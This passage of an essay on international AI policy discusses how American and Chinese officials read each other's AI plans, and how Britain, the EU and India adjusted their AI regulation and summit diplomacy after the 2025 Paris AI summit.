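If that result carries over to AI, Chinese leaders can promise a domestic audience world leadership and then do little about it without penalty. American analysts should then discount the rhetoric, just as Chinese analysts should discount a campaign speech about beating China. The experiments don't show whether either side does so. They tested ordinary citizens, not officials whose job is to read foreign speeches, and a dispute over islands stirs feelings that a dispute over software may not.

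The American reaction to China's 2017 plan is a closer historical parallel, because American officials and companies were reading a rival's plans for itself, and they took them seriously. According to Transformer, American technology and defense circles took notice at once, and an article sponsored by the consultancy Booz Allen compared the moment to the space race. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned that China's plans "should concern all Americans". The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

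The plan cannot have caused all of that increase, since AI improved enormously and defense companies lobbied for the money. Still, Americans treated a Chinese economic plan as a challenge, and there is little reason to assume that Chinese officials read American plans more charitably. Their muted response to the Commission could mean that they saw it only as advice, or that they took it seriously and said nothing.

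### Britain, the EU and India after Paris

America's partners had to decide how much to adjust to an administration that had openly told them what it wanted. The Paris speech exposed what Adamson and Madhani (2025) called a "three-way rift" over AI, and the partners had little to gain from being caught between the sides.

On February 14, 2025, days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or free speech, two subjects that irritated Vance. The new name also fit Britain's complaint that the summit statement neglected national security, so Britain may not have chosen it to please Washington. The institute kept testing advanced models, with a much larger budget than its American counterpart.

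In the week of the Paris summit, the European Commission dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI, and that November it proposed delaying the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses. It kept the act's duties, which took effect in August 2025, for companies that make the most capable general models. European leaders had wanted simpler rules to help their own companies before Vance criticized European regulation, so American pressure probably reinforced a change that was already coming.

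India had the most direct reason to adapt, because it was hosting the next summit and a second American refusal to sign would have embarrassed it. The New Delhi text stressed national sovereignty and voluntary measures, and India got both the United States and China to sign it. India gave up little of its own program to get the American signature, because it also wanted investment and did not want a foreign regulator.
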